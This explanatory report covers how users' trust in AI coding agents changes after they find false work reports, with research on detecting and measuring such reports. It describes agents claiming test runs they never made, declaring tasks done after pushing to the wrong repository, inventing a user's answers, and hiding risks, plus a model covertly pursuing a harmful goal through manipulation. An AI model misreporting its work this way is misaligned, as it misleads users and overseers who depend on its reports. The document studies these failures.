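# Trust repair after users discover that an AI agent misdescribed itself or its work

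## What it means to lose and regain trust in an AI agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. When it finishes, it gives the user a work report, an account of what it did and achieved. Some of these reports are wrong. An agent may list a check it never made, or describe a half-finished feature as complete. A false self-description is an agent's false or unsupported claim about its abilities, limits, actions or results, whether or not anything like intent was involved. A user who discovers one has to decide how much to rely on the agent from then on. Psychologists study the same problem between people under the name of trust repair, and robotics researchers also study it.

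Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to change how an online shop calculates shipping costs and then run the shop's tests. The agent reports that it made the change and that all 48 tests pass. Later, she opens the command log for another reason and sees that the agent never ran the tests. She runs them herself, and all 48 pass.

The code was fine, but the agent based its report on a check that never took place. Most people would say the developer has lost trust in the agent, and "trust" here covers several things that can change independently.

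*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025), a review of how different disciplines use the word "trust", starts from a distinction on which philosophers and psychologists agree: trust is an attitude of the person who depends on something, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing itself. When a developer discovers that an agent invented a test run, she loses trust in it, but its trustworthiness has not changed. The agent was just as likely to invent a test run the day before, when she still trusted it. Its trustworthiness could also change without her noticing, if the company ships an update that makes its reports more or less accurate.

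Trust is a user's willingness to depend on the agent, given how she expects it to behave. Reliance is what she does with the agent's work, whether she accepts, checks, redoes or refuses it. She may trust the agent less and still merge its next change unread because a release is due at five o'clock. Or her employer may introduce a server that runs every test before any merge, so she stops relying on the agent's word about tests although her trust in it hasn't changed. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that still supplies much of the field's vocabulary, argues that trust guides reliance without fully determining it, since workload, lack of time and the effort of using a system also affect reliance. Baltes and colleagues object to software-engineering studies that measure trust by the share of suggestions developers accept, because many developers distrust the accuracy of AI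 assistants and adopt them anyway.

Her mental model is what she believes about what the agent can do, how it works and when it fails. She might discover that the agent had no permission to run commands in that project, and that it tends to report a test run whenever someone has asked for one. Her mental model would then be more accurate than before the incident, and her trust might fall no further. Or she might learn nothing about the cause and feel let down, in which case her trust would drop and her mental model would stay as poor as it was.

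### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The standard account of what trust rests on comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), which concerns pairs of people in organisations. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor it. Being willing to take a risk is, on their account, different from taking it. People also differ in how readily they trust anyone at all. Beyond that, trust depends on how a person rates the other party on three grounds:

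- Ability is skill within a particular domain. A colleague may be excellent at technical analysis and still be the wrong person to approach an important customer.
- Benevolence is the extent to which the other party seems to want to do good to the person who trusts, profit aside. Their example is a mentor who helps a protégé without any duty or reward.
- Integrity is the perception that the other party keeps to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Among the things people judge it by is whether actions match words.

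Mayer and colleagues hold that each ground can vary independently of the others, and that a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. The developer's case shows why the separation is useful. The agent's code passed every test, so she has no new reason to doubt its ability to write code. But its words did not match its actions, and Mayer and colleagues list that kind of mismatch under integrity. She could also suspect that the agent is bad at keeping track of which commands it has executed, which would be a lack of ability.

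Research on trust repair classifies a breach of trust by how the user interprets it. It is a competence violation if she attributes it to lack of ability, and an integrity violation if she attributes it to dishonesty or disregard for accepted principles. The same empty log can be a competence violation to one user and an integrity violation to another. A repair statement is what the agent or its maker says afterwards to restore trust. Esterwood (2023), in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*, describes the four usual kinds: an apology expresses regret, a denial rejects or shifts the blame, an explanation gives reasons, and a promise commits to doing better.

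Scholars disagree about whether a program can have integrity to violate. Mayer and colleagues limit their definition of trust to parties that the trusting person perceives as acting with volition. Baltes and colleagues report that some philosophers think it makes no sense to say current AI "betrays" anyone, because it is not conscious. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, called the idea of trustworthy AI conceptual nonsense. Others have adapted theories of trust to machines. Lee and See replace the three grounds with counterparts that don't require a mind: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They also observe that people attribute motives to automation as it takes on human features such as speech.

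We can probably predict what users will do without settling this dispute, because a user's reaction depends on her own attribution. Users do seem to judge a language model's character separately from its skill. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a model that was secretly pursuing a harmful objective. About half used an interface that exposed the model's manipulative tactics as the conversation went on. They rated the model 0.85 standard deviations less ethical than the others did, but only 0.52 less capable, and their intention to act on its advice was also 0.52 lower. However, the model hid a motive and did not misreport any work, and an intention reported on a questionnaire is not the same as actual reliance.

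Whoever has to fix the agent needs to know the true cause of the misdescription as well as the perceived one. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) emphasizes the difference between reliability failures and strategic deception, which can work by selective disclosure even when every stated fact is true.

### Calibration

It would be a poor result if the developer went back to trusting the agent as much as she did before, because its reports are no better. Her trust can be judged by its calibration, which Lee and See define as the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and the automation's capabilities. Trust that exceeds the capabilities is overtrust and may lead to misuse. They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its crew did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned. Trust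 that falls short of the capabilities is distrust and may lead to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

The same standard applies to behaviour, which is easier to observe. A user's reliance is well calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is on the task. *Over-reliance* means accepting the agent's work when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting or redoing it when it is right. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines these terms for AI predictions, and this report extends them to agents. The developer over-relied when she accepted the claim about the tests. She would under-rely if she now threw away the shipping code and rewrote it by hand, because that code was correct.

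Two more of Lee and See's terms explain how she could avoid this. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, large differences in what systems can do produce only small differences in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A developer whose trust is highly specific would keep accepting the agent's edits, stop accepting its statements about tests, and reassess after an update. If her trust has low specificity, she has a single level of trust for the whole agent, and one bad report lowers it for everything the agent does.

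A fall in reliance is an overcorrection if it is larger than the discovered falsehood justifies, and it often spreads to tasks unrelated to the falsehood. The opposite failure is a gradual return to accepting the agent's claims unchecked, although its reporting has not improved. Researchers who use a questionnaire only about trust could mistake that return for a successful repair. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* describes the goal as appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance, and warns that a language model can sound confident, warm and empathetic whether or not it has demonstrated competence.

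### Why a false report is worse than a mistake

If the agent had written faulty shipping code and reported that six tests failed, the developer would only have learned something about its ability. She could still have used its reports to find weaknesses in its work. A false report gives her reason to doubt the later reports she would use to judge its next piece of work.

This matters more as agents work for longer on their own. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, observe that developers rarely follow each action, so the report often becomes the primary account of what changed, both for them and for any later agent that resumes the task. They treat success at a task and faithfulness in reporting it as distinct properties. An agent can accurately report that a job is unfinished, and it can make a false claim alongside work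 it really did. In one session they examined, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. The passing tests would not have revealed the mistake. Yang and colleagues identified an unfaithful claim in 37% of 435 sampled reports and none in the rest, so users can't simply disregard agents' reports, as they could if the reports were always wrong.

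Baltes and colleagues set out a distinction from philosophy between justified trust, which rests on good evidence, and well-grounded trust, which matches the trustee's real performance. Their example of trust that is justified but not well-grounded is a person who relies on performance reports that turn out to be forged. The developer was in a similar position before she opened the log, and she had done nothing unreasonable.

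Experiments on AI advice suggest that people depend heavily on a source other than the AI to calibrate their trust in it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, they could not tell good advice from bad by talking to the model, and the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%. These were short puzzles with two possible answers, and no model in the study described its own work, so applying the results to agents is an inference. It is a fairly natural one, because a user who does not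 check the work has only the agent's own report for feedback.

An agent that reported tests it had not run may try to repair trust by explaining why or by promising to run them in future. But the explanation and the promise are also self-descriptions, and they come from an agent that has just proved unreliable.

### What the evidence consists of

Very few experiments have tested what users do after discovering that an agent misdescribed its own work. Smith and colleagues come close by studying hidden motives, and Jones and colleagues by studying wrong advice. Otherwise, we have to infer what happens to a developer's trust from cases of people lying to other people, from errors by robots and automation, and from logs of coding agents at work.

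Experiments on deception between people are the best guide to what happens when a user reads a false report as dishonesty, because they include a listener who discovers that a speaker told her something false, which is hard to find in other research. Rezaei Khavas (2021), in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, contrasts research on trust between people, which centres on moral trust, with research on automation, which treats machines as having no motives and asks how well they perform. How much of the human evidence applies to AI agents is uncertain. Lee and See advise caution because automation has no intentions of its own and because the relationship is not symmetrical, since a machine does not care how its user sees it. They describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some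 believed they were handing it to another operator, though the same automatic controller did the work in every case. Delegation to the supposed human depended on how participants thought others saw them, but delegation to the machine did not. Lee and See suggest that people may feel they share responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it with a machine.

Robot experiments let researchers control when a failure happens, how often, and what the machine says next. In the simulated warehouse that Esterwood built, a participant and a robot process ten boxes together, and the robot breaches trust by picking a box with the wrong serial number. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports trust measurements at the start, after a success, after a scripted failure, after an apology and after a short reflection, which show trust falling and recovering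 in the same people. In that study, 90% were willing to try again after one failure and 63% after two. But a robot that picks the wrong box makes its mistake in full view and has claimed nothing about itself. Events in these sessions also follow one another closely. *When Robots Say No* (2025) suggests that in one earlier experiment, where no repair strategy brought trust back to its original level, the violations may have come too quickly for any recovery. It is also unclear how well this literature applies to software agents, since most trust research, according to *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), concerns systems that recommend or inform rather than act.

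Logs have the realism that both kinds of experiment lack. SWE-chat, the collection that Yang and colleagues used, records developers working with coding agents on their own projects, including what they wrote and did after challenging a false claim. In sessions where a user had caught a false claim, 40% of the user messages analysed expressed dissatisfaction, against 18% in a comparison sample. These messages show annoyance, some of which may be due to broken software, and Yang and colleagues say they are not evidence of changes in trust. Their follow-up cases also include only claims that a user challenged and the agent then admitted were false, so they exclude falsehoods that nobody noticed. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which replays recorded sessions with new agents, adds that the developers in such collections chose to publish their work, and that those in SWE-chat are mostly early adopters writing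 open-source code. The most serious gap is that logs can miss the users who lost the most trust, because sessions whose output the developer abandoned may leave no log, and a developer who stops using the agent leaves none from then on.

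## Establishing what the agent got wrong about itself

A user who catches an agent misdescribing itself or its work first needs to find out which claim was false and what is still true. In the shipping example, the agent had changed the calculation but had not run the tests. If the developer concludes only that "the report was false", she can't tell which parts of the work to keep. She can find out which claim was false without deciding whether the agent lied.

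### Four kinds of claim

Agents make four kinds of claim about themselves, and each needs different evidence to check.

- *Abilities and limits.* An agent may claim a capability it lacks or deny one it has. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which concerns chatbots, also counts commitments that a system can't plausibly keep, such as a promise to keep information private. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, mention a coding agent that declined to take a screenshot although it had a browser-control tool available.
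- *Actions taken.* Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with logs of what they did. One agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the remote repository, but its log contained no push.
- *Results achieved.* In a session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user that a new search would show every serious finding. The search page went on requesting 100 at a time.
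- *Causes given.* Another agent in their collection blamed silent audio on one component in a chain, although nothing it had observed singled that component out.

A user can usually check a claim about an action against the command log. Claims about results are harder to check, because an agent can carry out every step it describes without achieving the result. The agent in the search example, for instance, did change a limit. To check a stated cause, the user needs an observation that would have come out differently if the cause were something else. To check a claimed ability, she can look at the agent's tools and permissions, or have it try.

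### What coding agents misreport

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset that Yang and colleagues used, which was built from public repositories whose developers had installed a recording tool. The recordings include the agents' commands as well as their messages, so researchers can compare the two.

Yang and colleagues began with 1,221 annotations that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept cases in which the user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had then admitted the error or corrected the claim. This left 395 claims, which they compared with the records of each session. They could classify what was wrong with 339. They couldn't classify the other 56 because the records didn't show the state of the work, even though the agent had conceded that the claim was wrong.

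An agent's admission that it was wrong is not proof, since some agents concede points they should defend. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes tests in which a user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. In six such exchanges, Codex went along with the user every time without mentioning the contradiction, and Claude Code never did.

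The 339 claims fall into four categories. Some belong to more than one, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

| Category | Claims | What an agent reported | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | A rebuilt plugin should start normally | It had passed a test with a simulated client, and it hung when the user started it |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | A code check was "all clean" | The agent had kept only the output line showing that the check ran; a later check found a formatting error |
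| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A tool prints no completion message in a trial run | The user produced a trial run that contained the message |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A fix was deployed and healthy | The health result belonged to an older version, and the new one had not started |

In 110 of the claims in the largest category, the agent declared something complete or correct when a required part was missing or faulty. In 71, the work failed under a condition the agent had promised it would handle. In 56, the agent treated an intermediate step as proof that the whole thing worked.

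Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. The typical false report in this collection describes work the agent did but exaggerates the results. A user who checks only whether the agent ran the commands it listed will miss most of these exaggerations.

Yang and colleagues also distinguish claims the records contradict from claims that go further than the records support. An unsupported claim can still be true, as the shipping developer found when she ran her tests.

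### A push to the wrong repository

A false report can contain much that is true, as in the case that Yang and colleagues label r6748. The user wanted the agent to update an existing pull request, a proposal to merge one branch of code into another. This pull request took its code from a contributor's fork, a separate copy of the repository, so the agent needed to push its work there. It instead pushed its tested merge to a new branch in the main repository and reported "Done."

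The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the agent's report. The agent tried pushing to the branch name it expected, but the pull request didn't change. It eventually discovered that it had been using the wrong repository, added the fork as a destination and pushed the merge there. A final check showed that the pull request contained the new commit and could be merged cleanly.

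The agent's "Done" was therefore only partly true. The merge existed, the tests had passed and a push had succeeded, but the pull request had not changed. The user could keep the merge and the test results, and only the update to the pull request had to be redone.

Yang and colleagues propose that a completion claim should name the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and whatever remains unverified. By that standard, a correct report could have read:

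> I merged the changes, and all 225 tests pass on the merged code. I pushed the merge commit to a new branch in the main repository. I have not checked whether the pull request now contains it.

The agent could have written this without knowing that anything was wrong. The user would have known from the last sentence where to look. Better still, the agent could have checked the pull request before reporting, and would then have found the mistake itself.

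### How common false reports are

Yang and colleagues chose the 339 claims because they were disputed, so those claims can't show how often agents misreport their work. In a separate random sample of 500 sessions, with one report from each where possible, they found that 37% of reports contained an unfaithful claim. Of those 162 reports, 100 contained two or more, so a user who finds one false claim in a report has good reason to check the rest.

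That percentage includes minor exaggerations. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports a much lower rate for severe cases, 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions. Transluce, an AI research lab, had a language model judge whether each agent had oversold its work. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant, such as an invented test result, or if it had serious consequences, such as an untested change going live. Claims that the agent had some basis to believe did not count as flagrant. The two figures are compatible if most unfaithful claims are overstatements with limited consequences.

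Claims of completion deserve the most suspicion. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the records of their work. In all nine reports that the records did not support, the agent claimed to have finished. In another 21, the agent admitted partial completion or failure, and the records contradicted none of these reports. The numbers are small, but they suggest that users can trust an agent's admission of failure more than its claim of success.

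*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found a similar pattern on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, where 75.8% of failures by agents that explicitly signal completion came with a false signal of success. Agents did better on the small staged tasks in *Low-Cost Assays*, where most of the 14 configurations, run 12 times each, never reported the job as done after taking a shortcut. The frequency of false reports evidently depends a good deal on the task and on what researchers count.

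### How users find out

Users often discover a false report when they try to use the work. Tang and colleagues describe a developer who asked an agent to recheck, item by item, whether a task was finished. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because a database column was missing.

Some users notice a falsehood because a detail looks implausible. One user in Yang and colleagues' collection asked how the number of pending to-do items had jumped from 6 to 14. The agent had added four, so the correct total was ten. Others recognise a falsehood because it is about them. In a session that Transluce examined, an agent was supposed to interview the user about design decisions, but its broken question tool returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented answers and recorded them as the user's decisions. The user, who had not been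 asked anything, wanted to know where the answers had come from.

Agents rarely correct themselves unprompted once a problem has surfaced. Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of them from SWE-chat, across 1,639 repositories. They identified 16,118 episodes of misalignment, which they define as breakdowns that become visible when the developer objects or corrects the agent. Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of episodes. Only 9.33% of all episodes, whatever the problem, were visibly resolved in the conversation. Of those resolutions, 91.49% came after the developer pushed back, and agents corrected themselves in 2.99%. The last figure probably understates self-correction, because the data rarely include mistakes that an agent fixes before anyone complains.

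Inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, while the overall rate of misalignment per user message fell. A category's share can grow because other problems become rarer, so this does not necessarily mean that agents' reports became less accurate. When Tang and colleagues analysed editor-based and command-line sessions separately, the share rose in both groups, but neither rise was statistically significant.

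Misalignment also tends to carry over from one session to the next. After a session with any misalignment, the next session in the same repository had a 0.519 probability of containing some too, compared with 0.336 after a session without any. A persistently unreliable agent could produce this pattern, but so could a difficult project or a developer who objects readily. Either way, a new session is no reason to assume that the problem has gone. The conversation often doesn't show why a self-report was inaccurate, and Tang and colleagues could not determine a cause in about 48% of cases.

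Once a user objects, sorting out the claim usually takes several exchanges. Yang and colleagues counted a mean of 4.29 further user turns per case and a median of 3. The agent's recorded response and execution time averaged 12.71 minutes, with a median of 5.57, excluding the time users spent reading and thinking between messages. When the researchers set aside each user's first challenge, 30.71% of the remaining messages still expressed dissatisfaction, against 17.90% in the comparison sample.

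An annoyed message can still contain useful evidence. One user complained that a feature was "broken still" after a fresh build with a new checkpoint, which gave the agent a specific case to test.

### Falsehoods that nobody notices

Tang and colleagues' collection, like the cases that Yang and colleagues drew from it, lacks falsehoods that no user objected to. The random sample of 435 reports avoids this problem, but it still comes from SWE-chat. *AgentLogs* (2026) argues that SWE-chat is biased towards successful outcomes because developers have to install the logging tool and commit its records.

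Relying on users' objections probably distorts the mix of categories as well as the total. Users soon notice when a promised feature doesn't work, which may partly explain why overstated success dominates the disputed cases. An invented test run is much easier to miss if the code happens to be correct, as it was in the shipping example.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked a sample of claims by hand, whether or not a user had complained. In most of the unsupported claims they found, the agent reported a result without taking any action that could have produced it. For example, one agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files.

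Outside coding, *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) found that in a study of 100,000 chatbot conversations, users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of failures. Experienced developers also have habits that could hide false reports. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, some of whom treat test results as a guarantee that code is correct, a habit that would have failed in r6748.

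Reports also leave out much of what might make a reader suspicious. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a final report mentions about one action in eleven. Any summary has to omit some things, but the omissions can hide important facts. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, describe an agent that realised a password change could cause a server error for a user logged in on another device, but did not convey the risk in its progress reports.

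Xu and colleagues asked a language model questions about the state of 37 coding tasks. It answered 52.0% correctly when given only the agents' reports and 92.7% when given the full record. The agents answered 93.6% correctly when asked directly. It is therefore worth asking an agent specific questions, although the researchers wrote theirs from the full record, while a user can only ask about what she already suspects.

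### Checking reports automatically

Automatic checks could catch some of the falsehoods that users miss. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses the language model GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report and compare each with the session's earlier records. Their four categories guide its search, and it returns evidence with each judgement.

In a test on 2,356 claims from 409 reports in the random sample, FaithDetector caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model, given the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, caught 59.71%, and 78.75% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. On macro-F1, which combines these two rates and averages the result over faithful and unfaithful claims, FaithDetector scored 93.06% and the simple request 80.42%.

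The detector still misses about one unfaithful claim in eight. It also flagged a claim that a standard installation command had created a file, because the agent had not confirmed that the file was there, even though the command normally creates it. Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, which would make the detector look more accurate than it is.

Language models have done worse as checkers in other studies. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports that confident closing messages swayed models judging whether a task was complete. Giving the model the log doesn't always solve this. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare claims with logged actions, it accepted 67% of 99 sampled claims, while a human reader accepted 36%. A user who asks a second model to check a report should therefore ask it to point to the evidence,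 and look at that evidence herself.

### Tracing a disputed claim to its record

The steps below draw on Transluce's instructions for judging reports and on the questions that Yang and colleagues propose for reviewers.

1. Copy the agent's exact words and split them into separate claims. "Done" in r6748 becomes a merge, a test result, a push and an updated pull request.
2. Decide what would settle each claim. For an action, look for the command. For a result, look at the delivered thing itself, such as the latest commit in the pull request or the version running in production. For a cause, look for a test that rules out the alternatives. For an ability, look at the agent's tools and permissions.
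3. Read a record that the agent did not write, such as the command log or the repository's history. A chat transcript may not be enough. Tang and colleagues rejected many candidate cases because the agent could have acted outside the visible conversation.
4. Check that the evidence concerns the same version, place and conditions as the claim. A healthy service proves little about a fix if the old version is still running.
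5. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted, unsupported or impossible to determine. If the log is complete and contains no test command, a claim to have run the tests is contradicted. The code may still be correct.
6. Check the rest of the report, beginning with claims of completion. If the agent announced a plan, look for steps it never carried out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plan instead of the actual work.
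7. List what is still true and what remains to be done. In r6748, the only remaining job was to push the finished merge to the contributor's fork and confirm that the pull request had changed.

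## Measuring what the discovery changed

Once the shipping developer knows which claim was false, her team may want to know how the discovery changed her trust in the agent, her reliance on it and her mental model of it. Each of these needs its own measurement. Annoyed messages in coding sessions are a poor substitute, because an annoyed user may still accept every report the agent gives.

### Asking users how much they trust the agent

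The simplest way to measure trust is to ask for a single rating. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how much they trusted an AI to help them with a task. Longer questionnaires have separate questions on topics such as the system's reliability, its predictability and its developers' intentions. After a false report, it makes sense to ask users at least one question about the agent's work and another about its reports, since they have reason to doubt only the reports.

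Measuring trust repair requires an earlier rating for comparison, and the choice of that rating affects the result. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, average trust was 65.3 before participants had worked with the robot, 76.5 after it succeeded at a delivery, 57.0 after it failed and 65.6 after it apologised. The apology restored 44% of the trust lost when the robot failed, but that was enough to bring trust back to its starting level. A single early rating can also miss a recovery. Participants in *When Robots Say No* gave lower ratings straight after the robot broke their trust and higher ones later.

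People also trust a system more for some purposes than for others. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reported trusting a language model completely when errors were acceptable, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be right. In the same study, 49% of participants said the model's fabrications had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small fall and 31% a significant one. Participants reported these changes from memory, and some were probably reacting to an example the survey had just shown them.

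A trust rating's biggest weakness is that it doesn't show what the user does. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 people answer questions about meal planning for diabetes before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. In 203 cases, the participant's first answer was right and the AI's suggestion was wrong, and in 94 of those (46%) the participant switched to a wrong answer. Yet among participants who saw text explanations, average trust fell only from 5.2 to 4.9, a difference small enough to be chance.

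### Recording what users do

Reliance is visible in whether users accept the agent's work, switch to its answer, check it or take it back.

Acceptance is the easiest of these to count, but a high rate can be good or bad. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but Anthropic also warns that approval can become a habit. To interpret an acceptance rate, the team has to establish independently which reports were true. It can then calculate:

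- *Over-reliance* = false reports accepted ÷ all false reports
- *Under-reliance* = accurate reports rejected or redone ÷ all accurate reports

A person may also accept an answer because she had already reached it herself. To account for this, researchers ask for her answer first, then show her the AI's and let her revise. The switch rate is the share of disagreements in which she adopts the AI's answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice, 20 of which used this kind of two-step procedure.

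Researchers don't all use the same formulas for these disagreements. Srinivasan and Thomason calculate over-reliance as a share of the disagreements in which the AI was wrong, while Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides by all disagreements. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the over-reliance rate is 46% if the denominator is the 203 cases in which the AI was wrong and the participant right, but at most 14% if it is all disagreements, of which there were at least 684. Comparing two studies therefore requires checking their denominators first.

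Switching is hard to measure with agents because users seldom have an answer of their own to switch from. The developer had no opinion about whether the 48 tests passed until the agent told her. A researcher could ask her to guess beforehand, but guessing would probably make her read the report more carefully than usual.

Treating reliance as a choice between accepting and rejecting also misses partial reliance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often adopt part of a language model's output. It suggests measuring how much of the output survives in the user's final version, tracking how often the user verifies it, and planting errors to see whether the user notices. For work reports, this means scoring each claim separately. For example, the user whose agent pushed to the wrong repository was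 right to keep the merge but reject the agent's claim that the work was "Done".

Checking should be recorded separately because the two formulas leave out the effort it takes. If the developer spends half an hour verifying an accurate report and then accepts it, her under-reliance is still zero. She may also open a log without reading it, so counting opened logs can overstate how much she checked.

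Users take work back by reverting changes, rewriting them or interrupting the agent. Some reversals reflect changed requirements rather than distrust. Interruptions also don't necessarily become rarer as users give an agent more freedom. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of Claude Code in which new users let it act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more often as they gained experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted it more often, which is closer supervision that a team counting only approvals would have missed.

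### How trust relates to the next decision

Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether a trust rating predicts what people do next. Laypeople answered two-choice science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. On each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI.

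The researchers compared each rating with the participant's decision on the next problem only when the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Thirty laypeople worked with a calibrated AI, meaning its confidence matched its accuracy, 30 laypeople worked with an overconfident AI, and 20 doctors worked with a calibrated AI. The calibrated AI was right 71% of the time and the overconfident one 64%.

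Across these three settings, trust correlated positively with the switch rate (0.80 to 0.95) and over-reliance (0.50 to 0.78), and negatively with under-reliance (−0.74 to −0.90). Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

A developer's trust rating won't predict her next decision nearly as well as these correlations suggest. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled all the decisions made at each trust level before calculating the correlations, which removes much of the variation between individuals. Some of the pattern may also come from people who always trust and switch more than others.

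The ratings were still useful. When the AI gave reasons against its own answer only to people who had just rated their trust above 8, their over-reliance fell by 10–23%. Trust was much harder to estimate without asking, and the best estimate from the interaction history had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's ratings. Asking also seems to do little harm, since people switched to the AI's answer at almost the same rate whether they had to give ratings (48.6%) or not (49.9%).

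### Asking users to predict the agent

To measure a user's mental model of the agent, a team can show the user a set of tasks and ask whether the agent will complete each one and whether its report will be accurate. If the developer learned the right lesson from the empty log, she will expect good code but doubt any claim about tests. She will answer no to both questions if she now distrusts everything the agent does.

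Her predictions about reports produce two rates. The hit rate is the share of accurate reports that she expected to be accurate. The false-alarm rate is the share of false reports that she expected to be accurate. Psychologists combine them into a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of zero means she can't tell accurate reports from false ones. If she only becomes more optimistic about all reports, both rates rise, but d′ may not.

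A developer who can predict which of an agent's claims are false may still rely on it poorly, for example by accepting a claim she expects to be false because she is in a hurry. She may also predict correctly for a bad reason, so it helps to ask her why she expects a particular report to be wrong.

### When an AI overstates its confidence

The closest experimental analogue to discovering a false work report is a study of misstated confidence, *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023). The two are comparable because an AI that claims to be 90% sure of an answer is making a claim about itself. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then learned the truth.

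For the first 10 questions, the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. It then gave five wrong answers in a row, each with a confidence of at least 70%. For the remaining 45 questions, its confidence was a good guide again.

Participants who saw the five confident errors bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that never saw them. They judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89% for the other group. An analysis of each person's bets before and after the errors estimated a drop of 1.4 cents. Their later winnings grew by 4.0 cents per question instead of 5.2.

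The researchers then varied the number of confident errors. A single error had no clear effect. After five errors, participants bet an average of 5.4 cents up to question 40 and 5.3 cents from then on, so their bets did not recover. Their judgement of when the AI was right did improve, from 86% correct to 90%, close to the 92% scored by participants who saw no such errors.

The damage also spread to other subjects. When only the maths answers or only the trivia answers were overconfident, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected subject and by 0.53 cents on the other.

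Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a proxy for trust, but participants bet on their own judgement, even when they judged that the AI was wrong. A low bet may therefore show uncertainty about the AI rather than distrust. The experiment took about seven minutes, so it can't show how trust changes over weeks. The AI also returned to normal after its five errors, whereas an agent caught making a false report may make more.

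Later work supports parts of the result. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people who were helped to recognise an overconfident AI rated their trust in its stated confidence at 4.18, compared with 4.92 for those who were not.

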